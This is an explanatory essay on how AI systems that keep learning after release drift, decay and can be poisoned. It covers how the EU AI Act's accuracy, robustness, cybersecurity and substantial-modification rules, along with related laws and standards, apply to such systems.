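# Robustness and Cybersecurity Duties for AI Systems That Keep Learning in Deployment

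## What changes when a deployed AI system keeps learning

Continual learning is any process that updates an AI system's behaviour from new data after its release. Spam filters, credit models, hospital risk scores and chat assistants can all be updated this way, by the developer or by the software itself, using data produced as people use them. Testing a product only once, before sale, is poorly suited to such systems, because an accuracy figure measured before release may describe a version that is no longer in use a month later. Anyone who can influence the new data can also change how the system behaves, and errors can build up against one group of people while average performance still looks good. The EU AI Act and the US rules for medical devices both place duties on the makers of such systems, and how far those duties can extend depends on what changes after release.

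### Four kinds of deployed system

A frozen model keeps the parameters (the numbers learned in training, also called weights) it shipped with. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls such a model "locked". Its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* contrasts a locked model with a continual machine learning model, which has "a defined learning process to change its behavior". The same input may therefore produce a different output before and after a change.

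A periodically retrained model gets new parameters at intervals, perhaps every quarter or every year. Its developer can either train it again from scratch on all the accumulated data or update the existing version with only the new data. The textbook chapter *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* calls these strategies full and incremental retraining. With either strategy, somebody can test the new version before it replaces the old one.

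Online learning removes that pause, because the model updates as data arrive. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes a general scheme in which the model predicts each incoming case and a monitor compares the model's recent errors with a threshold. When the errors exceed the threshold, the software retrains the model on a sliding window of recent cases. Other online systems have no monitor and update the model after every case or batch.

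In the fourth kind, the weights stay fixed while a memory or a set of instructions changes. Many agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools) can learn in this way. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an agent 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks, four times each, and let it write short rules into a memory after every conversation. When the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate over the four rounds was 1.6 times that of the same model without memory. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, its success rate was 2.6 times as high as without memory. The three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, the agent met the same tasks in every round, and the feedback was never wrong, so the gains in ordinary use could well be smaller. But the experiment shows that a system's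 behaviour can change a great deal while its model file stays the same.

In a non-binding guide to the AI Act's robustness rules, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), advises that measures for continuous learning should cover both systems that learn automatically and systems that developers retrain through planned updates.

### What an accuracy figure covers

Test accuracy is an estimate of one quantity, the share of cases that a particular model *f* gets right in a particular population *P*:

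A(*f*, *P*) = Σ P(x) · P(Y = *f*(x) | x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is how often x occurs, and the second factor is the chance that the model's answer for x matches the correct answer Y. Developers estimate A by running the model on a sample of cases with known answers. If it gets 1,800 of 2,000 right, the estimate is 90%, and the usual 95% interval, 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000), is about 1.3 percentage points either way. For a group that makes up only 200 of those cases, with the same accuracy, it is about 4.2 points either way.

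That interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that *f* and *P* both stay fixed. An update replaces *f*, so the old figure describes a model that is no longer in use, even if the population has not changed. When drift replaces *P*, the model is still the one the developer tested, but the sample no longer represents the cases it handles. A system that keeps learning while its population changes has both problems at once.

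In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to write new facts into a compressed language model so that anyone can still recover the originally released file bit for bit. They do not claim that tests done on the release carry over to the updated model, because the updated model computes a different function. The original file still provides a fixed point of comparison, and it can be restored exactly if the updates need to be undone.

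In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that a test of a medical model at one place and in one period is only a snapshot, because patient populations and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time. They call for more testing, repeated and in more places.

A provider who plans to retrain could test the learning procedure instead of a single model. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, distinguish the performance of one fixed model from the expected performance of a learning algorithm. Suppose a hospital trains a model on records from 1990 to 2000 and never updates it. The time gap between the training data and current patients widens every year. If the hospital instead retrains every year on the latest ten years of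 records, the gap stays constant, and the natural quantity to estimate is the average performance of models trained this way. A developer can approximate this average by repeating the procedure on past data, but any single retrained version may perform worse than the average.

### Data drift and concept drift

Changes in the world can alter two factors in the accuracy formula. Data drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs. Khan and Sadaoui give the example of a weather model that is trained on autumn data and then used in winter. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and correct answers. This happens, for example, when a new strain of an illness appears and the same symptoms now point to a different disease. According to *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a rise in the average age of radiology patients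 changes P(X), while a new hospital protocol about which visual signs count as disease changes P(Y|X). The frequency of a disease, P(Y), can also shift, for instance in an epidemic, but only if P(X) or P(Y|X) changes, because P(Y) is the sum of P(Y|x) · P(x) over all inputs.

Definitions of "concept drift" vary. Khan and Sadaoui call a change in P(X) "virtual drift" and a change in P(Y|X) "real drift". They use "concept drift" for a change in either or both, as does the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020). Limiting the term to changes in P(Y|X) is more useful for anyone who has to monitor a system, because detecting the two changes requires different data. Software can detect data drift, a change in P(X), from the inputs alone. If only P(Y|X) has changed, the inputs look the same as before, and the provider needs correct answers for recent cases to detect the change. Those answers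 may come months late (such as whether a borrower defaults) or never.

Data drift changes how often each kind of case appears, and accuracy rises if easy cases become more common. Concept drift is more likely to do harm because answers that used to be right become wrong.

### How frozen models decay

A deployed model can become less accurate even if it is never updated, so forbidding updates would not guarantee that its tested accuracy holds. Van Calster and colleagues describe this happening to EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, using data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model's average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, mortality had fallen to 2.8% while the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, about 2.7 times the actual rate. The model's ability to rank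 patients by risk showed no systematic decline, so a hospital that monitored only the ranking would have missed the problem.

Performance can also decay faster. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tracks a classifier that predicts engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. Without retraining, the AUC fell in 52 weeks from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Retraining every quarter recovered much of the loss.

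*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest survey of how models degrade with age. It covers four standard types of model, trained on one-year stretches of 32 datasets on weather, airline delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. The datasets were chosen to contain no abrupt changes. Quality degraded with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, a figure that includes everything from slow worsening to sudden collapse. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year of good service while a simple linear model stayed accurate, so drift in the data alone does not predict when a model will fail.

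Providers want continual learning because of this decay, and because a system can learn things from new data that its original training did not cover. But retraining only partly offsets the decay. In a fraud-detection test in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a frozen model's F1 score (a combined measure of the share of frauds it catches and the share of its alarms that are correct) fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. Retrained versions scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the frozen model, but each of them then declined too.

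More retraining is not always better. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared update policies for a credit model on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. A policy that intervened only when drift passed set thresholds performed more steadily from year to year than annual retraining and cut retraining costs by about 73%, with a modest loss in ranking ability. However, Rahman and Tabassum chose the thresholds with the whole period in view, so a lender who had to fix them in advance might do less well.

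### An update that improves the average

In the earlier example, the model has 90% accuracy on 2,000 test cases. We can also assume that 1,800 of those cases come from a majority group and 200 from a minority. The provider retrains the model and tests the new version on the same cases.

| Group | Test cases | Correct before | Correct after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
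| Majority | 1,800 | 1,620 | 1,656 | 90% | 92% |
| Minority | 200 | 180 | 156 | 90% | 78% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,812 | 90% | 90.6% |

Overall accuracy has gone up, so a provider whose only rule is that an update must not lower it would release the new version. But errors in the minority group have more than doubled, from 20 to 44. With these proportions, a two-point gain for the majority can offset a loss of up to 18 points for the minority. A gap in accuracy between groups that appears or grows after release is called drift-induced bias.

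Checking each group separately would catch this case, since a 12-point drop is far outside the 4.2-point margin. It would not reliably catch a three-point drop, which is six extra errors in a group of 200. With 50 minority cases, the margin widens to about 8.3 points. A provider therefore needs a reference set (labelled cases kept out of training and used to compare versions) with enough members of every group that matters, and has to know who belongs to which group.

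Accuracy also counts two kinds of mistake together. The false positive rate is the share of people without a condition whom the system flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with it whom the system misses. If 50 of the 200 minority patients are ill, the 44 errors could be 29 missed patients and 15 false alarms, for a false negative rate of 58% and a false positive rate of 10%. They could also be 5 missed patients and 39 false alarms, for rates of 10% and 26%. Accuracy is 78% in both cases, but in the first most of the ill patients go untreated, and in the second many healthy people undergo needless tests.

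For systems that output a risk score, calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a model assigns a 20% risk, about one in five should have the event, both overall and within each group. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a doctor who advises a biopsy when the risk of serious prostate cancer reaches 10%. A model that overestimates the risk leads to many unnecessary biopsies, and if it overestimates for only one group, the patients in that group undergo them.

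Retraining can unintentionally change how a model treats people. In the hospital waiting-time data, Vela and colleagues found that a patient's age and gender could raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference, depending on when they trained the model. This finding concerns how the model weighs its inputs and does not directly measure unequal error, but it shows that a fairness check on one version is weak evidence about the next.

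An update can damage a model through catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what the model learned before. Liu and colleagues wrote several batches of facts into a language model one after another. After five later updates, the model retained 19.3% of what it learned from the first batch. Mixing some of the old material into each new round raised that to 84.8%. Cases from a small group are rare in any new batch of data, so what a model knows about them is at particular risk. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, calls for retesting the same evolving system's earlier abilities after each change.

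### Where the new data come from

Unlike the new data discussed so far, data produced by a system's own use are often not a fair sample of the world. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs affect the data it later receives or learns from. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of film recommendations, where viewers' tastes shift in response to what the system suggests and the shifted tastes then influence its later suggestions. A loop with more serious consequences forms when police patrol where a system forecasts crime, and the crimes they record there feed into its later forecasts.

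A good medical model can look inaccurate because doctors act on its warnings. If they save a patient the model predicted would die, the prediction looks like a false alarm in the records. As Van Calster and colleagues note, nobody observes what would have happened without the treatment. A model that learns from such records may come to rate the most treatable patients as low-risk.

A related problem is selective labels, where outcomes exist only for the cases that a system or its users chose to act on. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. Rahman and Tabassum used data on issued loans, so even their careful comparison cannot show how the models would have judged applicants whom lenders refused. If a model wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant, retraining it on the loans it approved provides no evidence of the mistake.

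Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a system learns from. To poison a frozen model, an attacker has to reach its training data before release, but an attacker may need only an account to poison a system that learns from its users. Fixed weights don't prevent this if outsiders can add to the system's memory. The memory service that Tablan and colleagues tested filters every contribution for malicious content. Their agent could store a lesson only after a conversation had ended and the verdict had been given, a rule they adopted to keep the agent's confident mistakes out of the store.

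## The EU AI Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate machines or toys, by setting requirements that a product must meet before anyone may sell or use it in the EU. The strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. Some are intended for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Others are products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops the system or places it on the market under its own name. A hospital or bank that only uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements.

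Article 15 is the part of the EU AI Act that deals most directly with drift, feedback loops and poisoned data. The full text of its five paragraphs is in the European Commission's *Article 15*. The article's duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards meant to explain how to meet them were late.

### Appropriate and consistent performance

Under Article 15(1), providers must design high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects "throughout their lifecycle". The Act sets no minimum score. Nolte and colleagues interpret "appropriate" using Articles 8 and 9. Article 8 ties the level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9 allows acceptable risk to remain. Article 9 also makes risk management a continuous process,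 so the provider has to reconsider the level regularly. If better defences against poisoning become common practice, a level that was appropriate at release may no longer be enough.

For a system that keeps changing, the duty to perform consistently matters most, but the Act defines neither "consistent" nor "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues see two possible readings of "lifecycle". It could mean the same as "lifetime", a word the Act uses elsewhere, and cover the period in which the system operates. It could also run from the first design to decommissioning, which would require providers to consider drift and attacks while designing the system as well as test for them at the end. Both readings include the time after release.

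To measure consistency, Nolte and colleagues turn to machine-learning research, which commonly uses the variance of a score over time (the average squared distance from its mean). Low variance would then count as consistent. Variance alone is a poor measure for learning systems. Suppose a system's accuracy in four successive quarters is 90%, 92%, 94% and 96%. The mean is 93% and the variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. A system that declines from 96% to 90% in the same steps has the same variance, and one that stays at 70% all year has a variance of zero. A usable test would also need a minimum level and a limit on decline. Nolte and colleagues leave the permitted variation to technical standards and Commission guidelines, because some variation is unavoidable and the tolerable amount depends on the use.

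Article 15(3) requires providers to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. It contains no rule about renewing the declaration after an update. AESIA advises providers to update the robustness documentation after every relevant modification, retraining or change in operating conditions, and to include new test results. It also recommends that providers state minimum acceptable values, and that deployers have a way to alert a human operator or switch the system off when the provider can no longer guarantee those values.

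The provider chooses the metric, and a poorly chosen one can hide a decline in performance. For example, a fraud detector might handle 1,000 payments, 10 of them fraudulent. At release it catches 8 of the frauds and raises 10 false alarms, which makes 12 errors and an accuracy of 98.8%. A year later it catches only 3 frauds but raises only 5 false alarms. It still makes 12 errors, so its accuracy is still 98.8%, although the share of frauds it catches has fallen from 80% to 30%.

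Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under one metric than under another, and they want official guidance on which to use. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that the metric must depend on how the system is used. A filter that selects videos for children should let through as few harmful ones as possible, even if it also blocks many harmless ones. For a system that detects shoplifters, false alarms may be acceptable if they allow it to miss few thefts. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which Tamponi and colleagues take as an acknowledgement that suitable ones are still lacking.

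Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, offers some protection against averages that hide harm to a minority. According to Nolte and colleagues, it calls for accuracy figures both overall and for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. If an update helped the majority and harmed the minority, as in the earlier example, documentation renewed after the update would show the harm to the minority.

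### Errors, faults and backup plans

Article 15(4), on robustness, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, covers deliberate attacks. Nolte and colleagues traced this division through the drafts and found that expert guidelines from 2019, on which the Act builds, still treated resilience to attack as part of robustness. The Commission's 2021 proposal was the first official document to separate the two.

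The two paragraphs also set different standards, because a system need only be "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the robustness duty is stricter, and suggest this may be because errors and faults are mostly within the provider's control, while attackers' behaviour is not. This reasoning is hard to apply to a system that learns from its users. A wrong label from a user is a robustness matter if it was a mistake and a cybersecurity matter if it was deliberate. The provider sees the same label in both cases and would probably use the same filter against both.

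Article 15(4) lists redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. AESIA illustrates this with an imagined system that helps police stations detect false crime reports. The provider runs the system in several data centres so that the service continues if one fails, and tests every new version before distributing it. Running several copies guards against breakdowns, but if the system has learned something wrong, every copy of the updated model makes the same mistake. To recover from that, the provider has to keep an earlier version and the data that produced it, and test that version on recent cases because it may be out of date.

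The agency recommends keeping past versions of data and models, and shutting the system down automatically when nobody responds to an alert within a safe period. Where people depend on the service, as in a hospital, a shutdown can also do harm, so staff need to know in advance how to work without the system.

### Which systems "continue to learn"

The last part of Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service". Providers must develop these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that possibly biased outputs influence the input for later operations. They must also address any such feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". A provider might, for instance, keep the system's own predictions out of its training data, or have people check a random sample of cases regardless of what the system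 predicted.

Which systems this sentence covers is disputed. Nolte and colleagues limit it to online learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters as data arrive. They link online learning to the phrase "adaptiveness after deployment" in the Act's definition of an AI system. They contrast it with offline learning, in which developers train a model once on a fixed dataset. An offline model can also be part of a feedback loop, since its outputs may change the behaviour of the people it makes predictions about, and its accuracy may then fall because nobody updates it. Nolte and colleagues think the provider may still have to address such a loop under Article 15(1), because it affects accuracy.

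A model that the provider retrains every quarter on data from its own use fits neither category well. AESIA advises extending the measures for continuous learning to such systems. This is a national agency's advice on good practice and does not settle what the law means, but there are good reasons to read the sentence the same way. Its wording does not require the learning to be automatic, and the harm does not depend on automatic learning either. For example, a lender that retrains once a year on the loans it approved has the same gap in its data as a lender whose model updates after every repayment.

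One argument for the narrower reading is that when developers train a new version, the product on the market has not itself learned anything, and they can test the new version before release. However, this test gives little protection if the test data come from the same feedback loop as the training data.

The two readings lead to different duties. Under the feedback-loop sentence, the provider must reduce the risk as far as possible at the design stage. Under Article 15(1) alone, performance only has to be appropriate and consistent. A loop that harms a small group without changing average accuracy might meet that standard, and the group would then have to rely on the Act's separate rules about bias in data.

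It is also unclear whether agents that learn by writing to a memory count as systems that continue to learn. Their parameters stay fixed, so they are not online learners as Nolte and colleagues use the term. But Article 15 regulates whole systems, and Nolte and colleagues stress that a system includes databases and other components besides its model, so an agent whose stored notes change its later decisions could well count. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and could answer both questions in them.

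### Why methods against forgetting do not correct biased feedback

For systems that continue to learn, AESIA recommends several techniques, among them experience replay and Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC). Both counter the catastrophic forgetting described earlier. With replay, developers mix stored old cases into each new round of training, as Liu and colleagues did. With EWC, they estimate how important each parameter was for the earlier tasks and penalise changes to the important ones. Training then minimises

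L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here L_new is the error on the new data, θ*_i is the value of parameter i after the earlier training, F_i is the parameter's estimated importance, and λ sets the strength of the protection. With a large λ, the model keeps more of its old abilities but learns less from the new data.

Such methods help providers meet the duty of consistent performance. AESIA also wants providers to report measures such as backward transfer, the change in a model's performance on earlier tasks after it learns later ones.

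The agency's example of the police system also illustrates a different problem, biased feedback. When the system misclassifies a report, officers can record whether the report was true or false, and anonymised copies of these corrections can go into the training data for later versions. AESIA considers it especially serious when the system classifies a true report as false, because the police may then not handle the report properly. That also makes officers less likely to discover the error.

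Suppose the system classifies 100 true reports as false and 100 false reports as true. Officers investigate every report marked as true and find 80 of the false ones. They recheck only a tenth of the reports marked as false and find 8 of the true ones. The next version learns from 80 cases in which the system was too trusting and 8 in which it was too suspicious, although the two errors were equally common. It will probably become more suspicious, and the police will overlook more true reports.

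Replay could dilute these skewed corrections with cases from before the system was in use, but it would add no information about the recent reports that nobody checked. EWC would keep the parameters near their earlier values, which would slow the change but also preserve any bias in the earlier version. The provider doesn't know whether the reports marked as false really were false. The police could investigate a random sample of them to find out, though this would take some of their officers' time.

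When correct answers are not available, AESIA suggests estimating performance from the model's own confidence. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 decisions, the estimate is that about 90 of them are right. This estimate is accurate only while the model's confidence matches its real success rate. After concept drift, or after training on skewed corrections, a model can be just as confident but wrong much more often. Providers therefore still need some verified outcomes.

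### The attacks named in Article 15(5)

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for certain kinds of attack. These include data poisoning; model poisoning, which targets pre-trained components used in training; adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err; and confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model. The training data of a continually learning system stay exposed for as long as the system is in use. Protecting the original dataset is therefore not enough, and the provider must also be able to find and undo a poisoned update.

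The list ends with "model flaws", a term with no established meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues propose reading it as flaws that allow someone to exploit an "AI-specific" vulnerability. The Act uses "AI-specific" without defining it, so they suggest imagining the AI model replaced with fixed rules written by people and asking whether the vulnerability would disappear. Large amounts of false feedback would have no effect on fixed rules, so the weakness they exploit is AI-specific, whereas a stolen administrator password would be just as dangerous in a rule-based system and is therefore an ordinary vulnerability.

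The phrase "unauthorised third parties" in Article 15(5) is somewhat hard to apply when the training data come from users, because a user with a valid account is authorised to give feedback but not to corrupt the model with it. The article probably still covers this user, since it lists data poisoning without limiting it to break-ins, but the wording could be clearer.

Another gap is that the Act mentions both technical and organisational measures for robustness, but only technical solutions for cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU's data protection regulation and its NIS 2 Directive on network security require both, and consider it unclear whether the AI Act implicitly does too. The omission matters for learning systems because many safeguards against poisoning are organisational, such as rules on who may label data and who approves an update. Deployers must take technical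 and organisational measures to ensure they use a system according to its instructions. This duty closes part of the gap, but deployers often have no control over how the provider trains the system.

Providers may also depend on other companies for the evidence they need. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 into a list of questions for builders of recruitment systems, developed with developers and compliance staff connected with an Italian bank. If such a system contains another company's language model, the system's provider is responsible for compliance but may lack the technical information to prove it. Article 25, as amended in 2026, requires the two companies to specify the necessary information and technical access in a written agreement. The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have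 separate duties under Article 55.

### Bias checks and monitoring

Under Article 10(2), providers must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases in their training, validation and testing data. The duty covers biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed and amended parts of the AI Act, left this duty in place. When a system trains on data from its own use, those data become training data, so the duty should extend to them.

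The Omnibus did change the permission to use sensitive data for such checks. Comparing errors between ethnic groups requires data on people's ethnicity, whose use EU data protection law restricts. Article 10(5) made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council deleted that paragraph and moved the exception to a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For these additional groups, Article 4a gives particular weight to biases that arise where outputs influence later inputs, as in a feedback loop. It allows them to run the checks but does not require them to.

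The conditions make long-term testing difficult. Testers may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They may not transfer the data to other parties or let those parties access it. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A hospital could therefore check a risk model on its own patients, but it apparently could not pass on data on their ethnicity to the model's provider. The deletion rule is also a problem for a reference set, which is most useful when the provider keeps it for years and tests every new version of the model on it. A provider could argue that bias correction in a learning system is never finished, but it is unclear from the text whether a regulator would have to accept that.

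Article 72 requires providers to monitor a system according to a plan once it is on the market. This monitoring is how a provider would find out that a system has drifted or that its errors for one group are growing. The original Act allowed the Commission to prescribe a common template for the plan, but the European Parliament and Council removed that power so that providers could fit the monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. Because the template is voluntary, two providers of similar systems may measure different things, and a regulator will find it harder to compare them.

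Deployers often hold the information needed for monitoring, such as whether a patient recovered. AESIA recommends that systems compute signs of degradation automatically and notify the deployer, who should report anomalies to the provider.

### What compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act proves

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU regulation from 2024, sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, from connected toys to antivirus software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026), it takes full effect in December 2027. Some high-risk AI systems fall under both this law and the AI Act. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's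 EU declaration of conformity covers them. The Omnibus added a matching rule to the AI Act, Article 42(3), to make the connection easier to see. The European Parliament and Council state in the recitals that the relationship between the two laws should stay the same.

Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act therefore does not show that a system meets the AI Act's accuracy or robustness requirements. Because the AI Act covers feedback loops in its paragraph on robustness, a provider with a complete declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act still has to show separately that it has dealt with them.

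Even for cybersecurity, a provider can rely on the Cyber Resilience Act only if its declaration covers the relevant requirements. In August 2026 ETSI, one of the three official European standards organisations, put forward 17 draft standards for the Act. Infosecurity Magazine reports that several require modern cryptography, secure default settings, an inventory of software components and the ability to update products after sale. These measures make it harder to break into a system or tamper with its files, but they offer little protection against a user who submits false data through the normal interface. The provider should therefore check whether its declaration covers data poisoning.

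The 17 draft standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are candidates to become harmonised standards but do not have that legal status yet. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains that a manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning the regulator treats the product as lawful unless someone shows otherwise. The first European standard for the law came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

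A certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 also counts towards the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as it covers them. Nolte and colleagues see a conflict, because the 2019 law defines cyber threats broadly enough to include accidents, while the AI Act treats accidents as a matter of robustness. A certificate might therefore cover accidental faults without counting towards the robustness requirement.

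### Standards that do not exist yet

Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards cited in the EU's Official Journal, should eventually resolve many of the open questions in Article 15. They are voluntary, but providers who follow them are presumed to conform to the requirements the standards cover. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act by 30 April 2025, including specifications for robustness and cybersecurity. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council cited delays in preparing the standards as a reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

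AESIA expects the draft standard prEN 18229-2 to become the basis for assessing accuracy and robustness once it is harmonised. Until then there is little to use, as Tamponi and colleagues found only one international document on AI robustness that the EU had adopted, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1. The report gives a general overview of ways to assess neural networks and doesn't cover other kinds of AI. Copyright also restricts access to it. Its adoption as a European document does not create a presumption of conformity, which requires a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal.

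The standards on bias are not finished either. Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, an opinion piece written before the EU gave the postponement final approval, describes the AI standards as work in progress. Its writer sits on the European committee that drafts them and leads the Norwegian working group on risk management, quality management and bias evaluation. The writer advises companies to keep preparing because the direction of the standards will not change. People outside the committees have had trouble following the drafting. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the process more transparent.

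Finished standards may still be too general. Tamponi and colleagues argue that nobody can test robustness without first specifying which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances the system should withstand, and both depend on the use. A medical scanner, for example, may have to cope with different radiation doses and patient sizes. They propose general standards for shared principles, more specific ones for each field, and a regularly updated collection of tests and benchmarks to which providers can contribute. This would give providers much more concrete help, but it would require many more standards, and even the general ones are late.

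Their method also starts from a fully trained system whose normal performance is known and measures how far that performance falls when conditions change. With online learning, normal performance changes at every update, so a standard for learning systems would have to specify which version serves as the baseline. If each version is compared only with the one before it, a system could get slightly worse at each of many updates and still pass every test.

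### Application dates and regulated products

According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the requirements for those systems, including Articles 10 and 15.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
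| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so it covers practically no systems until the classification rules take effect.

The Omnibus leaves the wording of Article 15 unchanged but may reduce its effect on regulated products. For most products under Annex I, the Commission can now limit specific requirements of Articles 9 to 15 where the product's own law already gives equal or better protection. By 2 August 2027 it must specify which systems and requirements are affected, and the limits may not lower the overall level of protection. If a product law was written for products that do not learn, it will be hard to judge whether it protects people against feedback loops as well as Article 15 does.

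The European Parliament and Council have moved machinery to the part of Annex I where Article 15 does not apply directly, so a factory robot that learns on the job will come under the EU's machinery regulation instead. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 72, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission's drafting will determine how much of Article 15's sentence on feedback loops ends up in the machinery rules.

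The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply to that model only after a significant change in its design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. For a system that keeps learning, when the duties apply depends largely on whether new parameters count as a new design. The recitals to the Omnibus mention "any significant change to the design" but do not mention learning. If the design includes only the learning procedure and not what the system learns, a recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could keep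 changing for years without having to meet Article 15.

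## When an EU-certified system changes enough to need a new assessment

Once a system has passed its conformity assessment, the provider must repeat the assessment if a change counts as a substantial modification. This test differs from the one for older designs. A provider that retrains a model every month needs to know before each release whether the change qualifies, since a full assessment every month would hardly be practical. The AI Act lets providers avoid repeat assessments by describing and assessing future changes in advance, but how precisely they must describe those changes is disputed.

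### The rule step by step

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. A change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions: it happens after the system goes on the market or into service; it affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the system passed its assessment; and the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) quotes the full definition from Article 3(23). The Act's explanatory paragraph on the subject, *Recital 128* (European Commission), treats the changed system as a new AI system.

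The recital is slightly stricter than the definition in Article 3(23). It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, while the definition covers only changes that do affect it. Recitals are not binding, so the definition should prevail. But a provider can show that a change left compliance unaffected only by testing the new version.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), explains the exception for learning systems in Article 43(4). When a system continues to learn after release, a change to the system or its performance is not substantial if the provider pre-determined it in the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The provider describes these changes under point 2(f) of Annex IV, along with the technical measures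 that will keep the system compliant as it changes. According to Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed the changes at the time of the conformity assessment. A remark in the manual that the model "may improve with use" would therefore not be enough.

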